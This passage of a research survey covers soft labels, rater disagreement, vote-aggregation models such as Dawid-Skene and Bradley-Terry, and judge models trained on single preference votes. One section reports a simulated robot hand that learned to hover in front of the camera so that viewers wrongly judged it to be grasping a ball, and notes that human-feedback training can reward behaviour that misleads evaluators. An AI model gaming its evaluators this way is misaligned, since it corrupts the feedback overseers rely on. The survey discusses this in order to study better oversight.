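The labels in the table's second row give every category the same probability, so they contain no information about the image, yet they reduced the calibration error as much as the pooled CIFAR-10S labels did. A lower calibration error therefore doesn't by itself show that labels are informative. Hard labels on ambiguous images apparently make a model overconfident, and almost any softening helps. Collins and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which takes a little probability from each hard label and spreads it evenly over all the categories. It requires no extra work from raters, and its calibration error was 0.175,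 lower than any in the table, although the estimate was imprecise.

A model can learn which items are ambiguous from raters' votes, but not from smoothed labels. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, using pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A model trained on the full vote shares was uncertain about roughly the same pairs as people were. The entropy of its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the entropy of the votes. The correlation was 0.49 when training used ordinary hard labels, and no higher when it used smoothed labels.

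The table doesn't show whether new labels help by conveying doubt or by correcting mistakes, since the original label of an ambiguous photograph may be wrong. Pavlovic and colleagues separated these effects using digit images, which raters could mark "unsure". They trained some models on the soft labels and others on the majority answers from the same raters. On handwritten digits that divided raters, soft labels cut one network's Brier score, measured against human soft labels, from 0.281 to 0.189. Correcting mistakes can't explain that gain, because both models learned from the corrected answers. On digits that raters agreed about, soft labels brought the same network's predictions no closer to the human distribution.

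### Seconds per image

CIFAR-10S used about an eighth as many raters per image as CIFAR-10H but took roughly twice as much total rater time. Collins and colleagues report a median of 32 seconds for a full CIFAR-10S answer, so six raters spend about 192 seconds on an image. CIFAR-10H raters took a median of about 1.8 seconds per vote on the same images, so 51 of them spend about 92 seconds, not counting their training. At $8 an hour, the base rate for CIFAR-10S, labelling 1,000 images would cost about $430 with stated probabilities and $200 with quick votes.

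One full answer takes as long as 18 quick votes, so comparing the two methods with a single rater each makes the advantage of stated probabilities look larger than it is. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether their labels are better once they count total time. They see more promise where raters are scarce, as in medicine, or where only one person's judgment matters, as when someone with impaired vision teaches an app to recognize their belongings.

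Quick voting might also need fewer than 51 people. When Kohli trained models on random subsets of the 100 votes, ten votes per item gave 87–95% of the improvement in how closely the model matched the human distribution. Learning which items were ambiguous took 20 to 50 votes. If these numbers carried over to photographs, ten quick votes would take 18 seconds and fifty would take 90. But Kohli expects the numbers to vary from task to task, and a task with ten categories may well need more votes than one with three.

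Most of the benefit of CIFAR-10S may be available without asking raters for probabilities. Collins and colleagues constructed labels that split the probability equally between each rater's two most likely categories, as if the rater had picked only those two. Models trained on these labels had a cross-entropy of 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full answers, a calibration error of 0.180, compared with 0.184, and a loss under attack of 8.6, compared with 8.4. They estimate that six raters would need 77 seconds per image to pick two categories each.

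No rater did the shorter task, though. The researchers took the full answers and discarded the numbers, and people who never have to think about probabilities might choose their second category less carefully. The time is also an estimate, because Collins and colleagues timed only the whole answer. They counted it as five inputs and assumed that each took a fifth of the 32 seconds. That is probably too long for a simple pick, since quick voters chose a category in under two seconds. Two picks from each of six raters might take closer to 20 or 30 seconds in total.

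| Task | Raters | Seconds per rater | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quick vote | 51 | 1.8 | 92 |
| Two categories with probabilities, plus exclusions | 6 | 32 | 192 |
| Two categories only (simulated) | 6 | 12.8 (estimated) | 77 |
| "Yes", "no" or "unsure" for ten digits | 6 | 12.5 | 75 |

The last row comes from Pavlovic and colleagues, whose 480 raters each judged about 70 images in a median of about 14.6 minutes. The time was measured on a real task, and the resulting soft labels improved calibration. But the images were of digits, which are easier to recognize than blurry animals, and nobody timed another question format on the same images.

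*Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) proposes an even simpler option, which is to collect a hard label and one extra piece of information about the other categories. Researchers could also save the slow questions for ambiguous images, since soft labels helped little on digits that everyone agreed about. Collins and colleagues could find the ambiguous images because CIFAR-10H had already collected about 51 votes on each image, but a new project would need a quicker screening method, such as taking a few votes on each.

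### Averaged and collapsed ratings

For many judgments of text, raters give a score rather than a category, perhaps from 0 to 4 for how offensive a remark is. Developers often average these scores or reduce them to yes or no before training a model. Both steps discard information the raters have already supplied, so keeping it would take no more of their time.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) gives the example of five raters who score an item 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2. The soft label is 20% for a score of 0, 60% for 1 and 20% for 2. The average is 1, as it would be if all five had given a 1, or if three had given 0, one 1 and one 4. With a cutoff at 2.5, the majority answer is "no" in all three cases. A model that learns only from the average or the majority can't distinguish a bland remark from one that a fifth of people find extremely offensive.

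*Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration*, an ICML 2026 paper, identifies this simplification as a cause of miscalibration. It compares models trained on averaged or collapsed scores with models trained on the full distribution of scores, across several subjective tasks. The models trained on the full distribution matched the spread of human judgments better and were better calibrated. Their predictions were at least competitive, and they had much less need for a separate calibration step after training.

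Reducing votes to a majority answer is a closely related simplification, and the loss can be large. In Kohli's sentence task, the model trained on majority answers had a calibration error of 0.090 against the full distribution of votes, compared with 0.031 for the model trained on vote shares. When Kohli measured calibration against the majority answer, the order reversed, with errors of 0.036 for the majority-trained model and 0.098 for the model trained on vote shares. A developer who checked calibration only against the majority answer would have chosen the model that was worse at representing disagreement.

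Adjusting a model after training may not solve this. A common method, temperature scaling, makes all of a model's predictions more or less confident by a single factor. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show, under simplifying assumptions, that fitting this factor to majority answers leads the model to underestimate disagreement among raters, and that the error is larger for more ambiguous items.

### Images with known answers

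All these tests score models against labels from people. A low cross-entropy on CIFAR-10H means a model predicts votes well, and the calibration test counts the raters' top category as correct. Neither can show whether the raters' own probabilities are calibrated, because testing that requires images whose correct answers don't depend on the raters.

*Crowdsourcing a labeled dataset using binary choices versus probability judgments* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2023) used images of white blood cells that three pathologists had independently classified the same way. Two hundred online workers said whether each cell was a blast, a type of cancerous cell, and another two hundred gave the probability that it was. Workers in both groups were right 66.3% of the time on average, counting a probability above 50% as a yes. Pooled answers were more accurate, with the majority vote right for 82.9%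 of images and the average probability on the correct side of 50% for 88.2%.

Averaging helps because a confident rater can outweigh several unsure ones. In an example from the same talk, three people judge whether a skin lesion is a harmless mole or a melanoma. Two put the probability of a mole at 55% and 60%, and the third puts it at 5%. A vote favours the mole two to one, but the average probability of a mole is 40%.

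So the stated numbers were informative but not necessarily calibrated. A later field experiment shows that they can shift easily. For *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) ran contests with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app for labelling medical images. Some people answered yes or no, and others set a slider and received scores under the binarized scoring rule. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The contests mixed these with images whose answers were known, and people received feedback on the known ones.

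People missed fewer blasts among the unlabelled images and raised more false alarms when half of the feedback images were blasts than when only a fifth were. This happened with both the slider and yes-or-no answers. The unlabelled images were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what people had learned to expect.

Epping and colleagues then corrected the probabilities. They multiplied the log-odds of each probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)), by one number, added another, and converted the result back to a probability, choosing the two numbers to fit the known answers. Correcting each rater separately didn't work well. When a fifth of the feedback images were blasts, the group averages came out far too low. In one example, about 75% of the images with averages between 0.29 and 0.43 were blasts. The researchers note that each rater had seen only a modest number of known answers, which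 makes individual corrections unstable. Averaging adds to the problem, for the same reason that vote shares tend to be underconfident.

A second correction, applied to the group averages, produced the best-calibrated labels in the experiment. It also reduced the share of blasts the group missed to about 9%, compared with 28% for pooled yes-or-no votes under the same feedback, with false alarms at about 3%.

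*Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, by the same group, reports that models trained on corrected soft labels were more accurate and agreed better with experts. It also reports a trade-off between a model's calibration and how well its uncertainty matches people's. Some trade-off is unavoidable if people are miscalibrated, because a model that reproduces their probabilities exactly will be miscalibrated too.

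## Correcting votes on factual claims for rater error

Like the blood-cell images, general-knowledge claims have known answers, so researchers can use them to check raters and the methods for combining their answers. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025), 376 people each estimated the probability that each of the same 1,200 claims was true, producing 451,200 ratings. Researchers can convert ratings above 50% to yes votes and ratings below 50% to no votes, then use the same data to see what they would lose by collecting only votes.

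| Method | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|
| One rater, on average | about 62% |
| Majority vote | about 70% |
| Average probability | 73–75% |
| Average log-odds | about 77% |
| Joint model of raters and claims | about 83% |

Averaging the probabilities lets a confident rater outweigh unsure ones, as in the skin-lesion example, and averaging the log-odds gives the confident rater even more weight. Suppose four raters put a claim at 40% and a fifth puts it at 98%. The vote is four to one against the claim, but the average probability is 52%, and the average log-odds, converted back to a probability, is 61%. The extra weight is justified if confident raters tend to be better informed. In this study, it improved accuracy by about seven percentage points over the vote.

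The joint model estimates both how likely each claim is to be true and how informative each rater's probabilities are. One person's 80% may be strong evidence, while another's is almost no evidence because she says 80% about false claims nearly as often as about true ones. The calculation needs no correct answers. It starts from a rough guess about which claims are true, uses the guess to work out how each rater's probabilities differ between true and false claims, uses those differences to improve the guess, and repeats. Dawid-Skene, the best-known method of this kind for plain votes, did worse on the yes-or-no version of the data than the joint model did on the full probabilities, so modelling the raters didn't make up for discarding their probabilities.

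Average probabilities were underconfident and the joint model was overconfident, the same pattern that Singer and colleagues found for votes. The correct answers to about 100 claims were enough to fix the calibration.

### From votes to the share of true claims

The simplest noise model for votes has two numbers. Suppose raters miss a true claim 20% of the time and accept a false one 10% of the time. If a share t of the claims are true, the expected share of yes votes is

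0.8t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.1 + 0.7t.

If 59% of the votes are yes, then t = (0.59 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.7, so 70% of the claims are true. The raw share of yes votes is too low because raters wrongly reject more claims than they wrongly accept.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If raters really accept false claims 20% of the time, the same 59% implies that 65% of claims are true. The correction also magnifies chance variation, especially when raters are inaccurate. For raters who say yes to 55% of true claims and 45% of false ones, an error of one percentage point in the share of yes votes moves the estimate by ten points.

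The same error rates give a probability for each claim. Before anyone votes, the odds that a claim is true are 7 to 3. A yes is eight times as likely for a true claim as for a false one (0.8 against 0.1), so it multiplies the odds by 8. A no multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or two ninths. After two yes votes and one no, the odds are

7/3 × 8 × 8 × 2/9 ≈ 33,

which is a probability of about 97%. The next table gives the other cases, and shows how the results would change if only a tenth of the claims were true.

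| Yes votes out of three | Probability true if 70% of claims are true | Probability true if 10% of claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 98% |
| 2 | 97% | 61% |
| 1 | 48% | 4% |
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.1% |

When 70% of claims are true, a claim that loses the vote two to one is still almost as likely to be true as false. These raters seldom accept a false claim, so a yes from them is stronger evidence than a no.

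The 97% is the probability that the claim is true, and it may not match any rater's belief. A rater who knew her error rates and relied only on her own judgment would put the claim at 95% after voting yes and at 34% after voting no, so the three raters could hold beliefs of 95%, 95% and 34%. The result would still be 97% if they were very overconfident, because the calculation uses only their votes and error rates.

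*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that correcting the overall share with known error rates works even if raters copy one another, since it uses only their average behaviour. Multiplying the odds once per vote, however, requires raters' errors to be independent given whether the claim is true. Applying the same correction to all claims can also fail if error rates differ between kinds of claims, such as medical claims and celebrity gossip.

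### Error rates without an answer key

A researcher can measure raters' error rates by mixing in claims with known answers. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate these rates from the raters' answers alone. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they developed the method to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers, and it has been widely used in crowdsourcing ever since.

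The method alternates between estimating the raters' error rates and estimating the probability that each claim is true. It can start by treating the majority answer to each claim as correct and counting how often each rater disagrees with it. Those counts give a first estimate of the error rates, which the odds calculation above uses to give each claim a probability. The next round estimates the error rates again, counting a claim at 97% as 0.97 of a true claim and 0.03 of a false one. The rounds continue until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximization, or EM.

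Suppose three raters, Ann, Ben and Cara, judge a very large number of claims, half of them true. Ann is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cara 60%, on true and false claims alike. The researcher doesn't know any of these figures. In the first round, the researcher estimates each rater's accuracy by how often they agree with the majority, which gives 88%, 86% and 70%. Cara's estimate is much too high because her own vote counts toward the majority. A second round brings the estimates to 86%, 84% and 63%, and later rounds move them slowly to the correct figures.

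This works because independent raters can agree more often than chance only if both tend to be right (or both tend to be wrong). Ann and Ben agree on 74% of claims, Ann and Cara on 58%, and Ben and Cara on 56%. Subtracting the share of disagreements from each gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. When errors are independent, each of these numbers is the product of two raters' individual margins, where a margin is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Ann's margin squared is therefore

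0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64.

Her margin is 0.8, so she is right 90% of the time. Ann's and Ben's votes alone would not be enough to calculate this, because two raters who were each right about 85% of the time would also agree on 74% of claims.

The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make Ann wrong 90% of the time. If "true" and "false" were swapped and every rater's accuracy were reversed, the votes would look the same. The researcher therefore needs an assumption beyond the votes to choose between the two solutions. *Blind Multiclass Ensemble Classification* (2017) uses the standard assumption that most raters are better than chance.

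Dawid and Skene had no proof that their procedure would find the right error rates, or that the data always determined them. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) describes later proofs for special cases, such as raters who err equally often on true and false claims. In general, each round of EM fits the votes at least as well as the one before, but the procedure can stop at a local optimum instead of the best overall solution.

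Estimating separate error rates for true and false items helps when raters make one kind of mistake more often than the other. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations in which raters overlooked items that belonged to a category more often than they wrongly included others. With three raters per item, majority vote recovered 79.4% of the labels, and Dawid-Skene, which estimates both error rates for each rater, recovered 88.1%. Weighting each rater's vote by a single measure of reliability did no better than majority vote, because it can't capture that a rater's yes is more reliable than her no. The simulated raters made mistakes independently, but real raters' mistakes are often correlated.

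### When raters share mistakes

Raters' errors in the 1,200-claims study were far from independent. If 376 people each had an independent 62% chance of being right about every claim, the majority would be wrong less than once in 100,000 claims. In the study, the majority was wrong on roughly 30% of claims. The joint model corrected some of these errors, presumably because better-informed raters were in the minority on those claims, but it still got about one claim in six wrong.

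Mistakes that raters share can cause overconfidence. Suppose that three of the raters from the earlier example repeat what one website says, and all vote yes on a claim. Treating their votes as independent gives a 99.9% probability that the claim is true. But the three votes amount to one, so the correct probability is 95%, and about one in twenty such claims is false rather than one in a thousand.

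The problem gets worse when the researcher also estimates the error rates from the votes. Raters who copy one another always agree, so Dawid-Skene can mistakenly estimate their error rates as close to zero, and their votes can then outweigh those of better-informed raters who disagree.

AI systems that judge items in place of people are likely to have this problem too, since many learned from the same text. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which tend to make the same mistakes. Assuming independence leads to the wrong label there, even when each judge's true error rates are used. The paper instead models how strongly each pair of judges agrees beyond what the truth explains. This makes the confidence more realistic but requires estimating a number for each pair as well as for each judge.

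When many raters share a false belief, collecting more votes only gives a more precise estimate of how common that belief is. Suppose 60% of the public wrongly believes a claim, and a researcher assumes that raters are right 70% of the time and err independently. If the claim started at even odds, a six-to-four vote makes it seem 84% likely to be true, and a vote of 60 to 40 puts the odds in its favor above ten million to one.

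Researchers can use claims with known answers to correct how confident the ratings are. If a researcher checks a hundred claims and finds that those rated 99% likely are true only 85% of the time, she can lower the rating of similar claims to 85%. This makes the probabilities calibrated on average, but it doesn't tell her which claims are popular misconceptions. To identify those, she needs outside evidence or more information about the raters, such as their viewpoints, which some systems for rating helpfulness take into account.

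### Rater quality in AI feedback

Researchers have started to apply the same methods to comparisons of AI replies, which have no answer key. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each pair of replies has a hidden true preference, which can be for either reply or a tie. They use Dawid-Skene to estimate how often each rater gives each answer in each of these three cases. They describe the true preference as a statistical summary of conflicting opinions rather than an objective fact.

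One of Huang and colleagues' datasets, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters. Averaged across raters and the three possible answers, the estimated chance of giving the "true" answer was 0.646, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Ordinary vote counting labelled 12% of the pairs as ties, while the corrected labels made 29% ties. They left these ties out of training and gave less weight to the remaining pairs on which reliable raters disagreed. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's replies with an older model's, length-adjusted win rates rose in all twelve comparisons, with gains ranging from less than 0.1 to nearly 12 percentage points.

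It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from identifying good raters. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't record who gave which answer, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of answers as if it were one person. The method still helped, which suggests that much of the gain may come from leaving out contested pairs. MultiPref raters had also answered one extra question about how confident they were. Simply removing the pairs with the least confident answers gave about half the full method's gain on one benchmark, Arena-Hard, and about a fifth on AlpacaEval 2.

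Dawid-Skene is a poor choice when raters disagree for reasons other than error. Kohli applied it to two sets of safety ratings in which people often disagree for legitimate reasons. It gave one answer a probability above 99% for 92% of the items in one set and 98% in the other. It also scored raters who held the minority view as incompetent.

The Bradley-Terry model is the usual starting point for ranking many items from pairwise choices. It gives each item a positive score, and the probability that a rater prefers item i to item j is i's score divided by the sum of the two scores. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) adds a quality q for each rater. As in the earlier inattention model, a rater judges properly with probability q and otherwise chooses at random. A single share of answers couldn't separate inattention from doubt,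 but answers from many raters judging the same images can, because the scores are the same for all raters while q differs.

Aczel and colleagues tested this on comparisons of 28 image-compression systems. They repeatedly resampled their raters and checked how often each method put the same system first as an official competition ranking did. With raters who hadn't passed screening, their method succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 24% for a version that ignored rater quality and 32% for an older method that accounted for it. With screened raters, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time. Even with unscreened raters, the rest of the ranking hardly depended on the method, so the gain is mainly in identifying the top system when raters are careless. The researchers disclose that two of them worked for a company that sells this kind of evaluation and that the company paid for the study.

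A rater with q = 0 contributes no information, but one who consistently gives the wrong answer, perhaps because she misread the instructions and clicked on the worse reply each time, is informative once someone notices. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two ways to allow for this. One lets the probability that a rater gives the answer the model predicts fall below one half, so that her choices count in reverse. The other multiplies the difference between two items' scores (on a logarithmic scale) by a trust factor for each rater, which can be negative. With a trust factor, a mediocre rater whose factor is positive makes fewer mistakes as the items get further apart, whereas a rater who flips a coin 20% of the time (q = 0.8) is wrong at least 10% of the time even on the most obvious pairs. The choice of method affects the measured strength of a preference, because the scores depend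 on how much of the inconsistency the researcher attributes to noise.

### Items that are hard for everyone

A single quality score for each rater ignores the item. Someone who reliably spots a rude reply may be unable to tell whether a legal argument is sound. One model that allows for this is GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) presents as an extension of Dawid-Skene. It sets the probability that a rater labels an item correctly at

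1/(1 + e^(−αβ)),

where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% of the time when β is 0.1. An evenly split vote may then mean that the item is hard, rather than that half the raters are bad.

When β must be positive, difficulty moves each rater's accuracy towards 50% but never past it, so the model can't represent a trick question that most people get wrong. Allowing negative β makes this possible, but the votes then no longer determine whether a claim is true. Every rater is as likely to vote "true" on a false claim with β = −1 as on a true claim with β = 1. The only reason to favour the true claim is the assumption that trick questions are rare.

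This is a serious limitation for AI feedback, because tasks get harder to judge as models improve. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's answer is likely to match her real preferences. If she can't check a reply's facts, choosing an inaccurate reply is weaker evidence that she doesn't care about accuracy. The resulting preference models gave factual correctness more weight than existing methods did. But the adjustment relies on knowing in advance which replies raters are likely to misjudge.

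Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied training with unreliable feedback, which they simulated using small language models and people working under time limits. Under these conditions, direct preference optimization, a common way of training on preferences, failed to improve models beyond what they had learned from example answers. They got better results by using the supervisors' comparisons of answers to decide which examples to replace with the model's own answers, then training on the improved examples. This method limits the damage a wrong judgment can do without estimating any rater's error rate.

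### Evaluators who misjudge what the AI did

A careful rater may also answer wrongly because she is mistaken about what happened. In a well-known case, people watched a simulated robot hand on video and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to grasp the ball. Viewers of the same video would tend to make the same mistake, so a noise model would treat their agreement as strong evidence of success. Such errors are not random, because training can favour behaviour that causes them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that RLHF rewards misleading behaviour whenever it tricks people into approving.

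Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modeling what evaluators believe the AI did. If a researcher knows that an evaluator mistakenly thought the robot hand was holding the ball, the researcher can treat her approval as evidence that she values grasping, not that she values a hand in front of a camera. Her feedback is still informative about her values even though she was wrong about what the robot did.

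Lang and Forré also consider code with a security flaw that the evaluator doesn't notice. To illustrate with made-up scores, suppose she gives 10 points each to two working programs, one of which has a hidden flaw. A researcher can't tell from these scores how much she would mind a flaw, because she didn't believe either program had one. Now suppose she gives 4 points to a third program whose flaw is obvious. If the researcher knows which flaw she noticed, he can infer that she deducts 6 points for a flaw and lower the score of the program with the hidden flaw to 4. If he assumes she noticed both flaws, he will estimate the deduction at only 3 points, because the two flawed programs average 7.

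Lang and Forré prove when this kind of inference leaves no ambiguity. Roughly, anything about the evaluator's values that affects how good the AI's real behaviour is must also affect how she would score something she believes she has seen. The hidden flaw alone does not meet this condition. Adding the obvious flaw meets it, but adding more evaluators who miss the same hidden flaw would not.

It is hard to find out what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré show that a researcher may not need an exact model of their beliefs if he has a broader model that covers the exact one. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of large AI models, adapted to mimic what a human evaluator would think was happening. They call this proposal preliminary, and their paper contains no experiments. A wrong model of beliefs could also do harm. If it implied that the evaluator had noticed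 the hidden flaw and still given the program 10 points, the researcher would conclude that she doesn't mind security flaws.

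## Judge models trained on single votes

The usual corrections for rater error need many answers from each rater or several answers about each item. A large collection of comparisons may have neither, because one person judged each pair of replies once. Developers can still get a probability for every pair by training an AI model as a judge. Such judge models already replace people in much of the testing and training of chatbots. The judge reads a prompt and two replies, A and B, and states the probability that a rater would prefer B. During training, the developer scores that probability against the single recorded vote.

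### Scoring a number against one vote

Suppose 70% of raters would prefer B, but only one has voted. Under the Brier score, the judge still does best on average by stating 0.7, because the earlier algebra also holds when the vote share replaces the rater's belief. The table compares two rewards for this case. The Brier reward is one minus the Brier score, with a vote for B coded as 1 and a vote for A as 0. The linear reward is the probability the judge gave to the reply the rater chose.

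| Stated probability of B | Average Brier reward | Average linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The linear reward is one minus the absolute gap considered earlier, so the judge gets the highest average reward by stating 1 when more than half of raters prefer B and 0 when fewer than half do.

Exact-match rewards, which give a model one point when its answer matches the recorded one, have the same effect. A model that answers B with probability p earns the linear reward on average, so training pushes it to give the more popular answer every time. It then behaves like a rater who applies a threshold, and the frequency of its answers no longer shows how popular each reply is.

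Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, trained a small model on questions from American opinion surveys, once with a logarithmic score, which is also proper, and once with an exact-match reward. They measured how far its predictions were from the real distribution of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. The divergence was 0.060 before training, 0.036 after training with the logarithmic score, and 0.182 after training with the exact-match reward.

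The Brier result holds only on average over many questions. For a pair whose vote is already known, the best prediction is 0 or 1, and a judge that memorized its training votes would output that. The judge has to train on many pairs that it treats as similar to learn a probability like 0.7. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a blunt, correct reply and a friendly one with a small mistake, and 700 of the votes go to the friendly reply. If the judge gives all these pairs the same probability that the friendly reply gets the vote, the best value is 0.7.

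A judge trained on single votes learns the average vote share among pairs it can't tell apart. If raters split 90 to 10 on half of those pairs and 50 to 50 on the other half, the judge will predict 0.7 for all of them, which is calibrated but off by 0.2 on every pair.

### Many questions or many votes

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to train a judge model on 50,000 votes. One judge learned from 5,000 pairs of replies with ten votes each, by imitating text that stated the vote shares. The other learned from 50,000 pairs with one vote each, through reinforcement learning with a proper score as the reward. The researchers ran the comparison on two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and tested the judges on 1,000 other pairs with ten votes each.

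In the table, "error" is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of the ten votes. The calibration error again counts the majority's choice as correct. Temperature scaling adjusts the untrained model's confidence by a single factor.

| Method | Gemma, error | Gemma, calibration error | Qwen, error | Qwen, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, states a probability | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
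| Untrained, reasons first | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.169 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Imitation, 5,000 pairs, ten votes each | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| The same, with written reasoning | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.103 | 0.110 |
| Brier reward, 50,000 pairs, one vote each | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| Logarithmic reward, 50,000 pairs, one vote each | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.147 |

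The Brier reward gave the lowest error with both models, but the judges were still far from accurate. An average squared gap of 0.076 means a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. Chance variation in the ten test votes can explain at most 0.025 of the squared gap, so the typical miss from the true vote share was at least 22 points.

Temperature scaling does well for such a simple method. The untrained models' probabilities for the answers "A" and "B" had an error of 0.116 for Gemma and 0.178 for Qwen. Fitting one number to these probabilities achieved about four fifths of the Brier reward's improvement for Gemma and about two thirds for Qwen. But rescaling can't change which reply a model favours. The rescaled models agreed with the majority on 81% of pairs for Gemma and 74% for Qwen, compared with 87% and 86% for the judges trained with the Brier reward.

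The calibration columns are a poor measure of how well the judges learned vote shares, because they leave out ties and treat the majority answer as the truth. Treating the majority answer as the truth caused the same problem earlier with the remark that 60% of people call polite. For Gemma, temperature scaling has the lowest calibration error, but the judge trained with the Brier reward came closer to the actual votes.

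The main comparison changed the training method along with the data, so the advantage of the 50,000 pairs might have come from reinforcement learning. To check, Li, Li and colleagues trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs that had ten votes each. That judge beat the untrained model but had lower agreement and worse calibration than the one trained on single votes. Adding pairs therefore seems to help more than adding votes per pair, at least for this model.

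This is plausible because the noise in single votes averages out over similar pairs, and each added pair also gives the judge a new example to learn from. With human raters, a vote on a new pair need not cost more than another vote on an old one, since each new voter has to read both replies either way.

Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the replies. The untrained Qwen model gave the same verdict in both orders for half of the pairs, and training with the Brier reward raised this to 90%. The model's stated probability for B should be the same in both orders, but it differed by 0.35 on average before training and by 0.10 afterwards. The training data included each pair in both orders, which probably helped.

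### Votes from a model and votes from people

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, cast all of these votes. It chose between the replies while playing one of seven personas, such as a safety advocate, a champion of brevity or an everyday user. The everyday user appeared four times as often as each of the others. The vote shares therefore describe how one model's choices vary with its instructions and with chance. People might disagree about quite different pairs of replies, and a mistake that Gemini makes in every persona looks like unanimous agreement.

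One of the two tests against human judgments used PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons, each judged by three people. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward matched the majority on 73% of them, compared with 66% for GPT-4, a much larger but older model. The two scored about the same (0.622 and 0.618) on a measure that gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie), while the corresponding Qwen judge scored 0.556. Some of the Gemma judge's higher agreement may therefore come from doing well on the more common verdicts.

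The other test used 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. People preferred an early version of Gemma to its successor 43% of the time. Trained Qwen judges came closer to this figure than untrained ones, and the best predicted 37%.

Neither test checks whether the number a judge gives for a pair matches how people split on that pair. PandaLM's three votes per comparison would have allowed at least a rough check. Even a judge that predicted human votes perfectly would repeat the raters' errors. *Judging with Confidence* argues that the training does no harm on questions with verifiable answers, but this is hard to check because it gives no scores on those questions for Gemma or Qwen before training.

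### Divided raters and torn raters

When votes split evenly, even a judge that has learned the vote shares exactly can't distinguish raters who disagree with each other from raters who are each torn. Li, Song and colleagues illustrate the problem with van Gogh's painting *Starry Night Over the Rhône*. Half of a population may see a peaceful river and feel content, while the other half thinks of a distant home and feels sad. In another population, every viewer may be torn between the two feelings. Votes split evenly in both populations, so a judge that outputs 0.5 is calibrated for both.

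The difference affects what a chatbot should do next. If people disagree with each other, it could ask which view its user holds. If each person is undecided, knowing who the user is doesn't help, but more information about the question might.

In real data, it is hard to tell how sure people are from how evenly they split. For *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model classified each comment as certain or uncertain. When the minority made up less than about 30% of commenters, the majority was usually more certain. Near an even split, either side could be more certain.

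*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports a similar loss in three collections of emotion labels. Raters may disagree about whether an emotion is present or only about how strong it is, and some raters tick more emotions than others. Converting the labels to vote shares can make very different sets of answers look the same.

One solution is to ask the same rater twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that we can measure persistent disagreement between raters by subtracting how often one rater disagrees with herself from how often two different raters disagree. The table applies this to three populations that split evenly on the painting.

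| Viewers | Two different viewers disagree | One viewer changes her answer |
|---|---|---|
| All torn, 50% content and 50% sad | 50% | 50% |
| Half 90% content, half 90% sad | 50% | 18% |
| Half always content, half always sad | 50% | 0% |

Some real disagreement between raters comes from individual raters being inconsistent. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) had people score ambiguous pictures of events and later score some of them again. The correlation between a rater's first and second scores was 0.79, where perfect consistency would give 1. The correlation between different raters was 0.67.

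Repeating a question shows whether people's choices are stable, but this is weaker evidence of how confident they are. A viewer who answers by threshold can be unsure and still answer consistently, and she may also remember her first answer.

### The cost of pooling

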